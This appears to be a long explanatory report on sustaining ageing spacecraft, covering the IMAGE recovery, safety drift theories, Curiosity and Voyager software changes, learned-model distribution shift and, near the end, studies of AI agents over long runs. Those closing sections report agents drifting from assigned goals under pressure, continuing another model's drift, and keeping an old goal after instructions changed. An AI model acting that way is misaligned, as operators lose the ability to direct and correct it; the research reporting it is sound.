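Tilley emailed the former chief scientist of IMAGE, who contacted Richard Burley, the former mission director. Burley gathered engineers who had worked on the mission, and they found that much of the ground system no longer existed. NASA had closed the operations centre and several of the ground stations. Other missions still used the control software, but their version was about a dozen versions newer and ran on a different operating system. Some of the files were on 16-year-old tapes, which Burley read with a backup tape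 drive borrowed from the SOHO mission.

By 26 January five antennas were tracking the signal, but its strength and frequency were not enough to prove which satellite had sent it. To read the data, a station had to know how the satellite arranged its bits. Those details are easy to look up for a working spacecraft, as Tony Garcia, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains in the lab's *Satellite Hunters* (2018), but the ones for IMAGE were incomplete. Garcia's team tried combinations of settings for more than seven hours on 29 January without success, and found the right one the next afternoon. The data contained IMAGE's identification number, 166. The rest of the data took two more days to decode and showed that the battery was fully charged.

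It also showed that IMAGE was running on a set of power electronics that engineers had believed dead since 2004. As with Voyager 1's heaters, engineers had drawn the wrong conclusion from a sound observation, and the error went uncorrected for more than a decade.

Commanding IMAGE was harder than listening to it. *Latest Updates from NASA on IMAGE Recovery* (Hatfield, 2018) reports that the team had to recreate the command software and find a computer that could run it before they could turn on the instruments. The signal began to break up on 22 February, before the team was ready, and was gone two days later. The antennas at Wallops Island and White Sands were not connected for both sending and receiving until early April. A strong signal returned on 9 May, but IMAGE acknowledged only a small fraction of the commands that engineers sent that day, and then contact failed again.

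IMAGE's signal was clear for about a month, but rebuilding a way to send it commands took more than two months. Nobody knows whether an earlier command would have saved the satellite. NASA could have kept the tapes readable, the signal settings complete and a copy of the command software working for much less than it costs to operate a satellite. The recovery got as far as it did because people who knew IMAGE were still alive and willing to help.

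### How a careful team comes to accept more risk

A team that loses people and equipment is less able to deal with trouble. Competent people can also end up working less safely than their rules were meant to ensure. This is harder to see, and three influential accounts offer explanations of how it happens.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed her theory of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle boosters, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Gradually they stopped treating such damage as a warning. The theory predicts that a team will widen its limits after each success, often with all the paperwork in order. Vaughan's evidence is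 a detailed record of the decisions, and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 added to it. Investigators found that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures, and that managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. Columbia is a useful second case because it happened after the book was published, although it involved the same agency and Vaughan contributed to the investigation.

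In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a 1994 accident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Over the previous years, each unit had adapted the written rules to its own daily work. The helicopter crews, for instance, had been using the wrong identification code for that area. These adaptations worked while the units had little to do with one another, but each unit still expected the others to follow the rules. Snook called the growing gap between practice and procedure "practical drift". On his account, local practice moves away from procedure in quiet periods, and the trouble appears when groups suddenly depend on each other, as a spacecraft's operators and its antenna network do in an emergency. Snook's reconstruction is thorough, but it covers only one accident.

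Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described an organisation working within three boundaries, which mark the points of financial failure, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push to save money and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that is. The model predicts that people will use up any safety margin unless something counters these pressures. Rasmussen drew on disasters such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. The National Academies' account of budgets that keep falling after the safe savings have run out matches the pressure he described, but it cannot show how close any mission came to the accident boundary.

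All three accounts are easy to fit to an accident afterwards. Investigators already know the outcome, and in experiments published in 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Most organisations also depart from their procedures somewhere. Suppose such departures could be found in 90 per cent of organisations that are about to have an accident and in 80 per cent of those that are not. Finding them would then raise an estimated 1 per cent chance of an accident to only about 1.1 per cent. Some departures make the work safer. At Mars Global Surveyor the team followed its procedures, so an audit that compared practice with the rules would have missed the problem.

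A fair test has to include cases in which nothing went wrong. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather made the seals more likely to fail. They looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 19 °C or warmer and on all four colder flights. Operators of an old spacecraft can keep the same kind of record by logging every missed contact, skipped check and accepted anomaly, including the many that have no consequences.

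## Changing the software of a machine out of reach

Operators also change an old machine on purpose, mostly by sending it new software. An update can reduce drift by correcting a design assumption that turned out wrong, for example that the wheel controller would only have to handle flat ground. It also adds drift, because the machine then runs code that nobody tested before launch.

### How an update reaches Mars

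NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 for a prime mission of about two years. *Six Years and 184 Tickets*, by Holloway, Denison and colleagues, describes three ways of changing its software. A hot patch alters the program in the computer's working memory. It disappears at every restart, so the rover has to install it again. A cold patch writes the altered program into permanent memory, and a full update replaces the whole program. By October 2022 Curiosity had received six full updates, three cold patches and 13 hot patches, and had installed the hot patches more than 57,000 times.

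Hot patches have one safety advantage. The rover leaves them out when it restarts in safe mode, so if a patch caused the fault, the restart removes it. By contrast, the Viking 1 lander's mission ended when a patch permanently overwrote software it needed to communicate with Earth. But hot patches become hard to manage as they accumulate. Six patches that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and two patches that work separately may not work together.

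In April 2016 Curiosity's software team proposed a full update, called R13, that would absorb the existing patches and make later ones safer. Other engineers added requests, bringing the total to 184. The project accepted 56 bug fixes and 53 new features, and turned down the other 75. An early estimate was $462,000 for seven changes, or about $66,000 each, and $659,000 for 18, or about $37,000 each. The larger package cost less per change because retesting a software module costs the same however many changes it contains. This is a good reason to bundle changes, though a large bundle makes it harder to tell which change caused a new fault.

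Engineers tested R13 in two stages. From July 2020 to May 2022 they checked that each change worked as intended. They then ran regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. These took 62 shifts and covered 12 areas, including power, driving and fault protection. R13 was approved for flight in September 2022.

The finished program was almost 22 megabytes, too large to send at once, so the team planned to compress it and split it into about 50 files. Engineers can check whether a file has arrived intact with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. If the rover and the ground calculate the same number, the file is almost certainly undamaged. With a good 32-bit checksum, random damage would go undetected about once in 4.3 billion cases. A checksum cannot detect mistakes that were in the file before it was sent.

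Curiosity's main computer has two pairs of memory slots for its program. It can start only from the pair that operators have selected, and if the first slot in that pair fails, it tries the second. The team planned to switch from the old software, R12, in four steps.

| Step | What the team does | If R13 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves R13 and R12 in the unselected pair | The rover is still running R12 |
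| 2 | Loads R13 into working memory and restarts from there | The selected pair still holds R12 |
| 3 | Selects the other pair, so the rover tries R13 first | The rover can start R12 from the second slot |
| 4 | Replaces R12 in the second slot with R13 | The rover cannot return to R12 by itself |

The team paused science to install R13 between 3 and 7 April 2023, according to JPL's *NASA’s Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade* (2023). The announcement mentions about 180 changes, which matches the number engineers proposed rather than the 109 they included.

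The second slot protects the rover if R13 fails to start, but gives little protection against a fault that appears months later, because by then the team has changed other things to suit the new software. R13 reset some stored settings to their default values. The defaults were safe, but engineers had to change many of them to keep the rover's existing abilities and make the new ones available. They also had to revise command sequences stored on the rover, the rules that operators follow and the planning tools on the ground. Going back to R12 after these changes would be another update, with its own risks.

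### When the ground twin stops matching

Much of the work of changing a remote machine's software depends on having a good copy of the machine. JPL has a nearly complete working twin of Curiosity, and engineers ran 41 of the 62 regression-testing shifts on it. They also used a bench with real electronics but simulated motors, and a simulator that runs on ordinary workstations. They could test driving and sample collection only on the twin.

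The twin was short of working hardware for much of the R13 campaign. One of its two computers was on loan to the team building Perseverance, a newer Mars rover, until September 2021. A navigation camera failed in April 2021, which left the twin without stereo vision for five months. In May 2022, within days of the start of regression testing, one of the computers failed too. Luckily, it was the one that used the broken camera, so the other computer and its cameras could finish the work. Holloway and colleagues thought a different pair of failures might have left them still dealing with the problem months later.

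The twin also spent about two years indoors while JPL rebuilt its outdoor test area. *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving*, by Maimone, Patel and colleagues, describes the indoor space as a strip about 3 metres by 9, which allowed drives of up to 4 metres. The walls were mostly white, so engineers hung a camouflage sheet to give the cameras something to track. In this space, the engineers could confirm that new driving software worked, but could not collect useful figures for its speed.

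Even a healthy twin is a copy of the rover as built, not the rover after ten years on Mars. It has newer joints and breaks down in different places. To apply a test result to the real machine, engineers have to reproduce the known wear, for example by simulating a weaker battery, and allow for the wear they don't know about. Curiosity's backup computer shows how far the original can depart from its design. Some of its permanent memory failed, so in December 2020 engineers gave it special software that made it usable in an emergency. The rover's two computers have run different software since then, which makes them less likely to share a bug, but the R13 team had to add a test of whether the two programs were compatible.

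Expertise was also scarce. Most of the original programmers had moved to other projects, and 27 developers, many of them borrowed, shared work equal to about 1.5 full-time jobs. When engineers tried to switch the electronics bench from Perseverance's configuration back to Curiosity's, they ran into problems that the missing experts might have solved quickly.

### The Voyager 1 memory repair

Voyager 1's engineers had no twin when its data became unreadable on 14 November 2023. Scientific American describes the signal as a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. The spacecraft still received commands and seemed otherwise healthy, but Waggoner, the JPL mission assurance manager, says in *Saving Voyager 1* that the team had "essentially no visibility" into its condition.

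The team traced the problem to the flight data subsystem, one of three kinds of computer on board. It packages science and engineering data before the radio sends them. Engineers had previously fixed corrupted memory by requesting a readout, finding the wrong bit and resetting it, but this time the computer that had failed was the one needed to send the readout.

Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem* describes how the team worked from yellowing schematics and records of old faults. The records showed what earlier engineers had done but often not why. Among those who helped was Bob Rasmussen, who had joined the Voyager team in 1975. He had come out of retirement in 2022 to solve an earlier case of garbled data and had stayed on call. The team sent a command about once a week, usually on a Friday, and had the reply by Sunday. This allowed only about 15 attempts between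 the first garbled data and the command that worked.

They sent that command on 1 March 2024. According to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft*, the command reset the program counter, which holds the location of the computer's next instruction. On 3 March part of the signal looked different. It was still not in the normal format, but NASA reports that an engineer with its antenna network decoded it and found a readout of the computer's entire memory.

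The readout showed that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, which fits the failure of a single chip. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each. Each chip stores 256 bits, one for each of 256 words, so the full memory needs

(8,192 ÷ 256) × 16 = 512 chips

Losing one chip leaves one unreliable bit in each of 256 words. A computer cannot safely run an instruction with an unreliable bit, so all 256 words become unusable:

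256 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 3.1%

Engineers could not tell whether the chip had worn out or an energetic particle had hit it. The computer originally had a backup, but EEJournal reports that the backup's memory failed in October 1981.

The lost code had to go somewhere else, and no free space was large enough to hold it in one piece. The team divided the code into sections, put them in different places, adjusted them to work together and updated every reference to the old locations (NASA, 2024). As a simplified example with invented addresses, suppose a 256-word routine starts at address 1000, and the free spaces are 150 words starting at 3000 and 120 words starting at 5000. The first space can hold 149 words of the routine plus a one-word instruction to jump to 5000, where the other 107 words go. Any instruction elsewhere that used to jump to address 1200 must now jump to 5051. If the engineers miss one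 such reference, the computer will jump into the broken memory.

The team had to do this by hand. Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that the computer's programming language was documented but that no development tools, test hardware or software emulators remained. The team could have written a simulation of the processor but decided it would take too long. Mellstrom said they verified the code only by inspection.

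The Voyager 1 team first sent only the code that packages engineering data, on 18 April. Signals took about 22.5 hours each way, so a correction to any mistake would have reached the spacecraft at least 45 hours after the faulty code started running. On 20 April the team received readable engineering data for the first time in five months, which showed that the new code worked. The team later restored the science data in the same way.

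Sending untested code was reasonable here because Voyager 1's data was already unreadable and other computers handle its commands and pointing, so a mistake in the data computer would probably have left the spacecraft no worse off. The same risk would have been hard to justify on a working computer. The repair also used up free memory, so engineers will have less room to move code into if another chip in the same computer fails.

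### How Curiosity's behaviour changed

Unlike Voyager's engineers, who wanted to restore an old function, Curiosity's have steadily added new ones. Some carry little risk, such as AEGIS, a program that picks rocks for study without waiting for instructions from Earth. A poor choice usually wastes no more than an observation. R13 made AEGIS easier to use and built it into the main program, so it is available even after a restart that leaves out optional software.

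Changing how the rover drives is more serious. The original controller turned each wheel at a constant speed, as if the ground were flat. When one wheel climbed a rock, the other five pushed it forward, and a sharp rock could puncture the wheel's thin metal skin. In October 2013, the wheels began to show damage unexpectedly fast.

Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2019), in *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover*, describe the traction control software that JPL wrote in response. It uses the rover's tilt and the movement of its suspension to estimate the angle at which each wheel meets the ground, then calculates how fast the wheel should turn to avoid slipping. In a simplified case,

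speed along the slope = forward speed ÷ cos(slope angle)

A wheel climbing a 30-degree face has to turn about 15 per cent faster than the wheels on flat ground. The motors have a maximum speed, so when the rover is driving at full speed, the software slows the other five wheels to about 87 per cent of that maximum.

JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017) says that engineers tested the software for 18 months, uploaded it in March 2017 and received final approval on 8 June. *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover* says the software was approved for normal use on 25 April. In ground tests, the software reduced the forces on the leading wheels by 19 per cent and on the middle wheels by 11 per cent.

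The benefit on Mars is harder to measure because the rover cannot sense the forces on its wheels. Toupet and colleagues used motor current as a substitute and compared about 3.6 kilometres of driving before the change with 3.6 kilometres after it. They report an 18.7 per cent drop in average current. But no single wheel's average fell by more than 12.4 per cent, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation, and the terrain also differed between the two periods. Over about one kilometre before and one after, all on fractured ground, they found a drop of 8.3 per cent, even though the later drives were steeper. About 8 per cent is the safer estimate. In the longer comparison, two wheel treads broke before the change and none after, which is encouraging, but two breaks are too few to prove much.

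Traction control also brought new problems. Drives took about 10 per cent longer and produced about twice as much data. In ground tests on high-friction terrain, a middle wheel sometimes rose off the ground, so engineers made the software detect this and lower the wheel. On Mars the detector triggered once every 4.6 metres on average. The software also added a time limit to each step of a drive, and in the first 146 drives the limit stopped the rover once, with its right rear wheel on a large rock. None of these behaviours existed when Curiosity landed, so the tests done by launch could not have covered them.

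R13 made a second change to driving. Curiosity measures its progress by comparing pictures taken about a metre apart, which reveals when its wheels are slipping. It used to stand still while it processed the pictures, but with the new software it drives on while processing them. Maimone and colleagues report that this raised the twin's average speed by 50 per cent, from 51.5 to 77.5 metres an hour. Those averages come from only nine short drives, three of them with the old method.

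With the new software, the rover notices a serious slip after two one-metre steps instead of one. That seems an acceptable drawback, since the operating rules already allowed up to 20 metres between checks. Engineers adopted that limit after Opportunity tried to drive more than 50 metres through sand, moved only two and buried its wheels. The new software also contained a bug that first appeared in 2015 on the rover's twin. Engineers could not reproduce it until 2019, when they obtained a simulator that could run several parts of the software at once.

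The most recent changes save power. Curiosity's generator weakens each year, as Voyager's do, and the rover uses less energy if it finishes its work sooner. It used to do tasks one after another. In 2021 engineers began studying which tasks it could combine, and by August 2025 it had sent data to an orbiter while driving, moving its arm and taking pictures, according to JPL's *Marking 13 Years on Mars, NASA’s Curiosity Picks Up New Skills* (2025). It can also go to sleep when it finishes ahead of schedule. A single activity may save only 10 or 20 minutes, but the savings add up.

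Combining tasks greatly increases the number of cases to test. Ten tasks done separately need ten tests, but they can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Engineers can test only the useful combinations if the planning tools prevent anyone from scheduling the others.

### Testing Perseverance's parts for a longer drive

New driving software can also wear out hardware sooner by making it easy to cover more ground. Perseverance had driven almost 40 kilometres in nearly five years by December 2025, more than 90 per cent of it with autonomous navigation. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reports that engineers have kept testing the rover's parts on Earth, and in the summer of 2025 certified the actuators that turn its wheels for at least another 60 kilometres. They also evaluated nearly all of its subsystems and concluded that these can work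 until at least 2031.

This is stronger evidence than the rover's good record so far, because it covers use that has not happened yet. But the announcement does not give the margin that engineers used, and JPL's usual rule for wet-lubricated parts would require a life test equivalent to at least 200 kilometres to support 100 kilometres of driving. The certificate covers the actuators but not their brakes, which JPL was still testing in 2026, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars*.

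Whether a certificate in kilometres holds also depends on the terrain and how the rover is driven. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perseverance climbed the rim of its crater between September 2024 and December 2025 with wider limits on tilt and slip than before. Steep, slippery ground can strain a motor more than flat ground does. Route planning is changing too. In December 2025 the rover followed two routes planned by an AI model, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Engineers therefore need to compare the loads in the life test with the loads measured on the rover's motors.

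### What the launch tests still cover

Software updates weaken some kinds of launch-time evidence much more than others. A radiation test of a memory chip remains relevant whatever program the chip stores, although the chip has aged since the test. A life test of a wheel motor depends partly on software, because the software controls how often and how hard the motor works. Tests of fault protection depend on software most, because they show how a particular program responded to particular faults. A new program may respond differently even if nobody meant to change that part.

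Regression tests replace some of this evidence, but they cover only a sample of the machine's behaviour. They are also poor at revealing small changes that accumulate. R13 raised the main computer's memory use from 29.3 to 30.1 megabytes, out of 32. The increase may look harmless, but it used up about 30 per cent of the spare memory. An engineer who compares each release only with the one before it could approve several such increases before noticing how little memory was left. It is safer to compare each release with the original margin as well.

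### When to leave a working system alone

Viking 1 and Mars Global Surveyor are the best arguments for leaving a working machine alone, because both worked until operators changed them. Mars Global Surveyor was lost after operators sent a correction to its settings to the wrong memory addresses. An old machine also has fewer backup parts to help it recover from a mistake, and its team may no longer have an accurate duplicate to test changes on or the people who wrote the code.

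Leaving software alone also carries risk, because the machine can keep deteriorating. Curiosity's wheels would have kept tearing under the original controller, and Voyager 1 would have kept sending unusable data. Waiting can also make a later update more dangerous, since experts leave and test equipment breaks. The R13 team made this argument in 2016, when it expected many experienced engineers to leave by the end of the year. Among other changes, it had the rover carry out the delicate steps of installing a patch, including checking the address and checking the memory's contents before and after writing. Such checks might well have caught the Mars Global Surveyor error.

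Whether to update the software often depends on how much longer the machine will run. Most of an update's risk comes at once, while the risk from an uncorrected bug builds up over the years. Suppose a bug has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of ending the mission, and the update that removes it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The update is worth the risk if the machine will run for more than two years, but not if managers expect to switch it off next year. Both figures are usually guesses, so a team should be reluctant to update when the two risks are close.

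A middle course is to leave the bug in place and avoid triggering it. Curiosity's project did this with 63 of the bugs that engineers wanted to fix, relying on operating rules and better procedures. This avoids the risk of new code, but operators then have to follow the rules for the rest of the mission, even those who join long after everyone has forgotten the reasons for them.

Engineers can also add a new function and keep the old one available. Curiosity's operators can switch traction control off, and do so for routine wheel inspections. But the rover has used traction control for 99.48 per cent of its driving since 2017, so the original controller, which was the one tested before launch, has had very little recent use on wheels that have changed a great deal.

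## When the machine's behaviour is learned

An engineer can check the rule behind Curiosity's traction control against geometry, but a learned component has no such rule. Training adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers inside it until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will respond to a new input. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. For a learned component, that context includes the training data, so the component can go out of date even if its code doesn't change.

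Some spacecraft AI is not learned. Since October 2023, Perseverance has scheduled its activities with On Board Planner, which adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Such planners usually rely on hand-written models. In *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (2024), Russino, Wang and colleagues warned that nobody would know before landing how much energy digging on Europa would take. If the estimate in the model proved wrong, an engineer could correct it alone. Correcting a learned component usually means retraining it, which can also change answers that were right.

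### Two ways for the data to change

Let x be what a component receives, such as a picture of the ground, and y the right answer, such as "safe to drive on". The chance of meeting a particular pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in operation differs from P(x, y) in the training data. A change in either P(x) or P(y | x) can cause it.

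In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a rover's classifier learned from pictures of a crater floor, and the rover then climbs the rim. The rocks look different there, but any given picture would have the same correct label in either place. The classifier may still mislabel the new pictures because it was trained on few like them.

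In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose the rover stays on the crater floor but its wheels wear thin. Sharp rocks that it could safely cross in its first year can now puncture a wheel. The pictures look just like the training pictures, but some of the training labels are now wrong.

Operators can look for covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, without knowing the right answers. To find concept shift, they have to compare the component's answers with what happened. That is harder on a remote machine, where nobody can inspect the ground or the wheels directly. Ageing makes concept shift more likely, because the right answer often depends on the machine's condition.

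### A detector with an ageing sensor

Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on alarms that trigger when a reading passes a set limit, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). Suppose the hypothetical Europa lander has a detector that learned its limit from early data. A healthy electronics box reads 20 °C on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 °C, and the detector raises an alarm above 23 °C. About 0.135 per cent of healthy readings pass that limit, so hourly readings produce about 12 false alarms a year.

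Now suppose the sensor's readings creep upwards by 0.2 °C a year, although the box stays at 20 °C. After n years, the chance that a healthy reading triggers a false alarm is

P(reading > 23) = 1 − Φ(3 − 0.2n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensor that drifts downwards causes the opposite problem. The last column of the table shows the chance that such a sensor triggers an alarm on any one reading when a fault has heated the box by 4 °C.

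| Years since training | False alarms a year, if readings drift up | Chance of catching the fault on one reading, if they drift down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 84% |
| 5 | 200 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,390 | 16% |
| 13 | 3,020 | 5% |

Operators would soon notice 3,000 false alarms a year, though they might respond by ignoring the detector. The downward drift is more dangerous because the false alarms almost disappear, so the detector would seem to be improving while it lost its ability to catch the fault.

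### Frozen models

A frozen model keeps the behaviour that engineers tested, but the conditions it was tested for may change. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They measured the models' errors at later dates, without retraining, and found that quality declined in 91 per cent of cases. Some models worsened gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed suddenly. The 91 per cent includes any clear decline, not only those that made a model useless, but it is still good evidence that a frozen model needs checking throughout its life, even if it performs well in its first year.

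The European Space Agency tested frozen models in its Mars Express Power Challenge of 2016. Mars Express uses much of its power for heating, and operators need to know how much will be left for science. Entrants received three Martian years of data and had to predict the current in 33 heater circuits over the fourth, which is nearly two Earth years. The competition showed that machine learning could make useful predictions over that period, but all the data came from before April 2018, when engineers began leaving the gyroscopes off most of the time, which reduced the heat they gave off. The heaters might then need a different amount of power for the same sunlight and planned activities. This would be concept shift, and a model trained on the earlier years would have had no examples of it.

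### Models that keep learning

Retraining can keep a model up to date, but it can also erase what the model learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A spacecraft detector that learns only from recent data could similarly lose what it learned from a yearly season of long eclipses.

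Retraining can also move a model away from what engineers validated. If the lander's detector learned a new normal temperature every month, the sensor's drift would cause few false alarms. But the readings would rise in the same way if the sensor were accurate and an ageing cooling system were letting the box slowly overheat, and retraining would hide that too. After thirteen years the detector would treat 22.6 °C as normal and raise an alarm only above 25.6 °C.

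Engineers can limit this risk by retraining on Earth and testing each version before sending it, as they would any other software update. Limited onboard computing power is another reason to retrain on Earth. Russino and colleagues note that a desktop processor from 2016 is over 1,000 times faster than the one Perseverance uses.

### What the telemetry benchmarks show

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends home. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to find faults in many years of such data. Its records for Mission 1 cover 14 years and contain 118 anomalies, and those for Mission 2 cover three and a half years and contain 31. The Mission 2 records also include 613 rare but normal events, such as planned manoeuvres, which a detector can easily mistake for faults.

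The benchmark's main score combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of events that the detector finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1, and the formula gives more weight to precision because false alarms waste operators' time. The benchmark also lowers the precision of detectors that flag too much normal data. The best score was 0.786 on a small group of Mission 1's channels, but 0.061 on all of them. On all of Mission 2's channels, a simple rule based on standard deviations scored 0.241 and beat the neural networks. These frozen detectors trained on the first half of each record and ran on the second. Their low scores reflect more than ageing, because monitoring more channels also creates more chances for false alarms.

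Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) later tried regular retraining. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, they trained a detector on one month of data, ran it on the next, and repeated this through both missions, including 161 times for Mission 1, which covers more than 13 years.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.852 | 0.721 |
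| Recall | 0.408 | 0.621 |
| F0.5 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Share of normal data correctly left alone | 97.7% | 80.1% |

These scores are much better than the frozen detectors' scores on all channels, though Alcarria and colleagues caution that the two sets are not directly comparable. The detector still missed about six in ten events on Mission 1 and flagged about a fifth of the normal data on Mission 2. Alcarria and colleagues chose the kind of detector for each mission using statistics from the complete records, which a team in its second month of operations would not have had. They did not use those statistics to tune the detector's settings.

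Their detector also adjusts its own alarm threshold, by no more than 5 per cent a month. This prevents sudden jumps, but twelve increases in a row could still raise the threshold by 80 per cent in a year:

1.05^12 ≈ 1.80

The detector removes extreme readings before each training run, which should stop it from learning a sudden fault as normal, but a fault that develops over several years might pass through that filter. Good results on one spacecraft may not carry over to another. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026), for example, describes a detector designed specifically for Mission 1.

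### Robots that learned on the job

The STRANDS project, which ran in Europe in the 2010s, put mobile robots to work in offices and a care home for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes et al., 2017) reports that over four deployments the robots operated for a combined 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres. They used this experience to improve, for example by learning how their surroundings changed with the time of day. But the average deployment lasted only 26 days, and people nearby could help a stuck robot, so the results are weak evidence of how robots would perform over years of working alone.

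### Two drives planned by a language model

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, planned Perseverance's two drives in December 2025. A language model is a learned component trained on very large amounts of text, and Claude was also trained on images. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope maps, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set waypoints for the rover. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

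Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and, JPL says, verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. They also reviewed the route themselves. On Mars, the rover's older navigation software could steer around obstacles between waypoints. A bad route from the language model would therefore have had to get past several checks before causing damage.

The review did change the route. JPL announced that the route was planned without input from human route planners, using the same imagery they rely on. But Anthropic reports that Claude had not seen pictures taken from the ground, which gave engineers a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. The engineers therefore divided that part of the route more finely. The change was small, but it shows why people should check which data a model has received as well as what it produces.

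Anthropic says the engineers expect this method to halve planning time. The two drives are good evidence that a language model can produce a usable route, but weak evidence of how often it would fail. A planner that failed on three drives out of four would still succeed twice in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

### Whether agents keep their goals

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. Over a long run, an agent may move away from the goal its operators gave it, which researchers call goal drift.

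Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated share portfolio. Each agent had to maximise profits or minimise emissions, while simulated news and emails pushed it towards the other goal. An agent that normally put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares but only 60 per cent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. When simply told to maximise profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful instruction reduced the drift considerably. With that instruction, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), about the length of a novel, though all four models drifted to some degree.

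Newer models did much better in a similar test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Every agent except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models the log of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and asked them to continue it. Several carried on drifting, although the original instruction was still there. Across the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

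Menon and colleagues also changed the instruction from maximising profits to minimising emissions partway through some runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without its extended reasoning, and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Extended missions often have new goals, so operators who update an agent's instructions would need to check that its behaviour changes too.

Each step in these simulations represents three months of trading, so 30 steps cover seven and a half years. But the agents made only 30 rounds of decisions, and the systems they ran on had no time to age. The experiments therefore test behaviour over simulated years more than over years of actual operation.

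More recent agents have worked on real software for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built computer games from written descriptions, typically in 2.6 to 7.9 hours. Another language model reviewed sampled steps from three sets of runs and judged that 96 to 100 per cent still served the goal. One agent followed its first plan less closely towards the end, mostly because the approved scope had grown. Staying on task did not guarantee a good result. Players rarely preferred Kimi K3's games, although 96 per cent of its sampled steps were judged to serve the goal. It had spent most of its debugging on checks that never ran the game.

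Other behaviour can change even when the goal does not. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations lost their trained manner of responding during long coding sessions, and sometimes stopped following the required output format. Shortening the session's history did not reliably fix this, but inserting one example exchange did. The main results come from a single session, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. A command in the wrong format could lose a rover a day if a checker caught it, and could have worse consequences if the checker missed it.

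Agents also behave differently when people or other agents keep pressuring them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods, and it bought a live fish before the venture went broke. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated societies of ten agents each, with the same rules and starting conditions but different models. In one society all ten agents were gone within four days, and in another all ten survived without a recorded crime. Some models behaved differently when mixed with others than they had among copies of themselves. A test of one agent alone may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour among others.

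### How far the tests fall short

None of these runs comes close to the length of the hypothetical lander's mission.

| Evidence | Length of run | How many times longer thirteen years is |
|---|---|---|
| Game building, Bai and colleagues | Up to 7.9 hours (median) | About 14,000 |
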